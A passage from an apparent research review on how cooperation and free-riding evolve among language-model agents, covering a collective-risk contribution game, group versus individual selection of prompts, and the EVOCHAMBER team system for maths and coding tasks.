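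The imitation rule matters too, because agents could copy members of successful groups instead of successful individuals. *When groups attract* (2026) asked six families of language models to choose between rules based on individual information, group information or both. The models slightly preferred the combined rule, but a stated preference does not show which rule would spread in an evolving population.

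### One group or many

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows how the range of comparison can change what selection favours. Six agents each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If they contribute fewer than 120 units in total, they lose all their remaining units with a given probability.

Suppose this probability is 90%, five agents contribute 20 units each, and the sixth contributes 18. The group misses its target by 2 units. The sixth agent can expect to keep 2.2 units and the others 2 each, while every member of a group that meets the target with equal contributions keeps 20. The sixth agent therefore does better than the rest of its group but much worse than members of successful groups.

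Huynh and colleagues measured the payoffs five models earned when they played with one another, then used these payoffs to simulate imitation between agents. In a population of six, which is a single group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed nothing in the last round. At 90% risk, groups formed under this selection met the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, when the risk was moderate or high, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its share. This result did not hold under weak selection or when the researchers removed some of the models.

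Luis Celiktemel and colleagues compared the effects of individual and group selection on evolving prompts in *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (2026). According to Huynh and colleagues, the prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial under group selection. If the model rewrote prompts the same way in both conditions, biased rewriting alone would not explain the difference.

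### Teams with no reason to free-ride

*EVOCHAMBER* also adapts individual agents, teams and a population, but its agents solve maths, coding and reasoning problems together and gain nothing by doing less than their share.

- Individual: each agent keeps notes on past tasks and an estimate of its skill at each type of task. After a task, the program moves the estimates of all three team members towards the team's score.
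- Team: besides the agent with the best record and one that needs experience, each team includes a partner whose skills complement the first agent's. The first agent decides whether the team will vote, debate, criticise a draft or divide the work.
- Population: after a failure or disagreement, the team works out what went wrong and passes the lessons only to agents that are weak at that type of task. At intervals, the program clones specialists, merges near-duplicates, removes agents that lag behind and creates new ones for neglected types of task.

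With the small model Qwen3-8B, the system solved 63.9% of a set of competition maths problems, compared with 48.4% for the best alternative method and 29.8% for a single agent. Agents that started identical developed into four or five stable specialists. Stopping agents from exchanging lessons reduced performance more than any other change, so sharing information seems to have mattered more than selecting agents.

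The program redraws teams for each task, so only the agents have descendants. They would have a reason to free-ride if each paid for its own tokens and went bankrupt when its money ran out, as in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market. Agents that left the work to their team-mates would then receive the same team reward while spending less, which would make the task a public-goods game.
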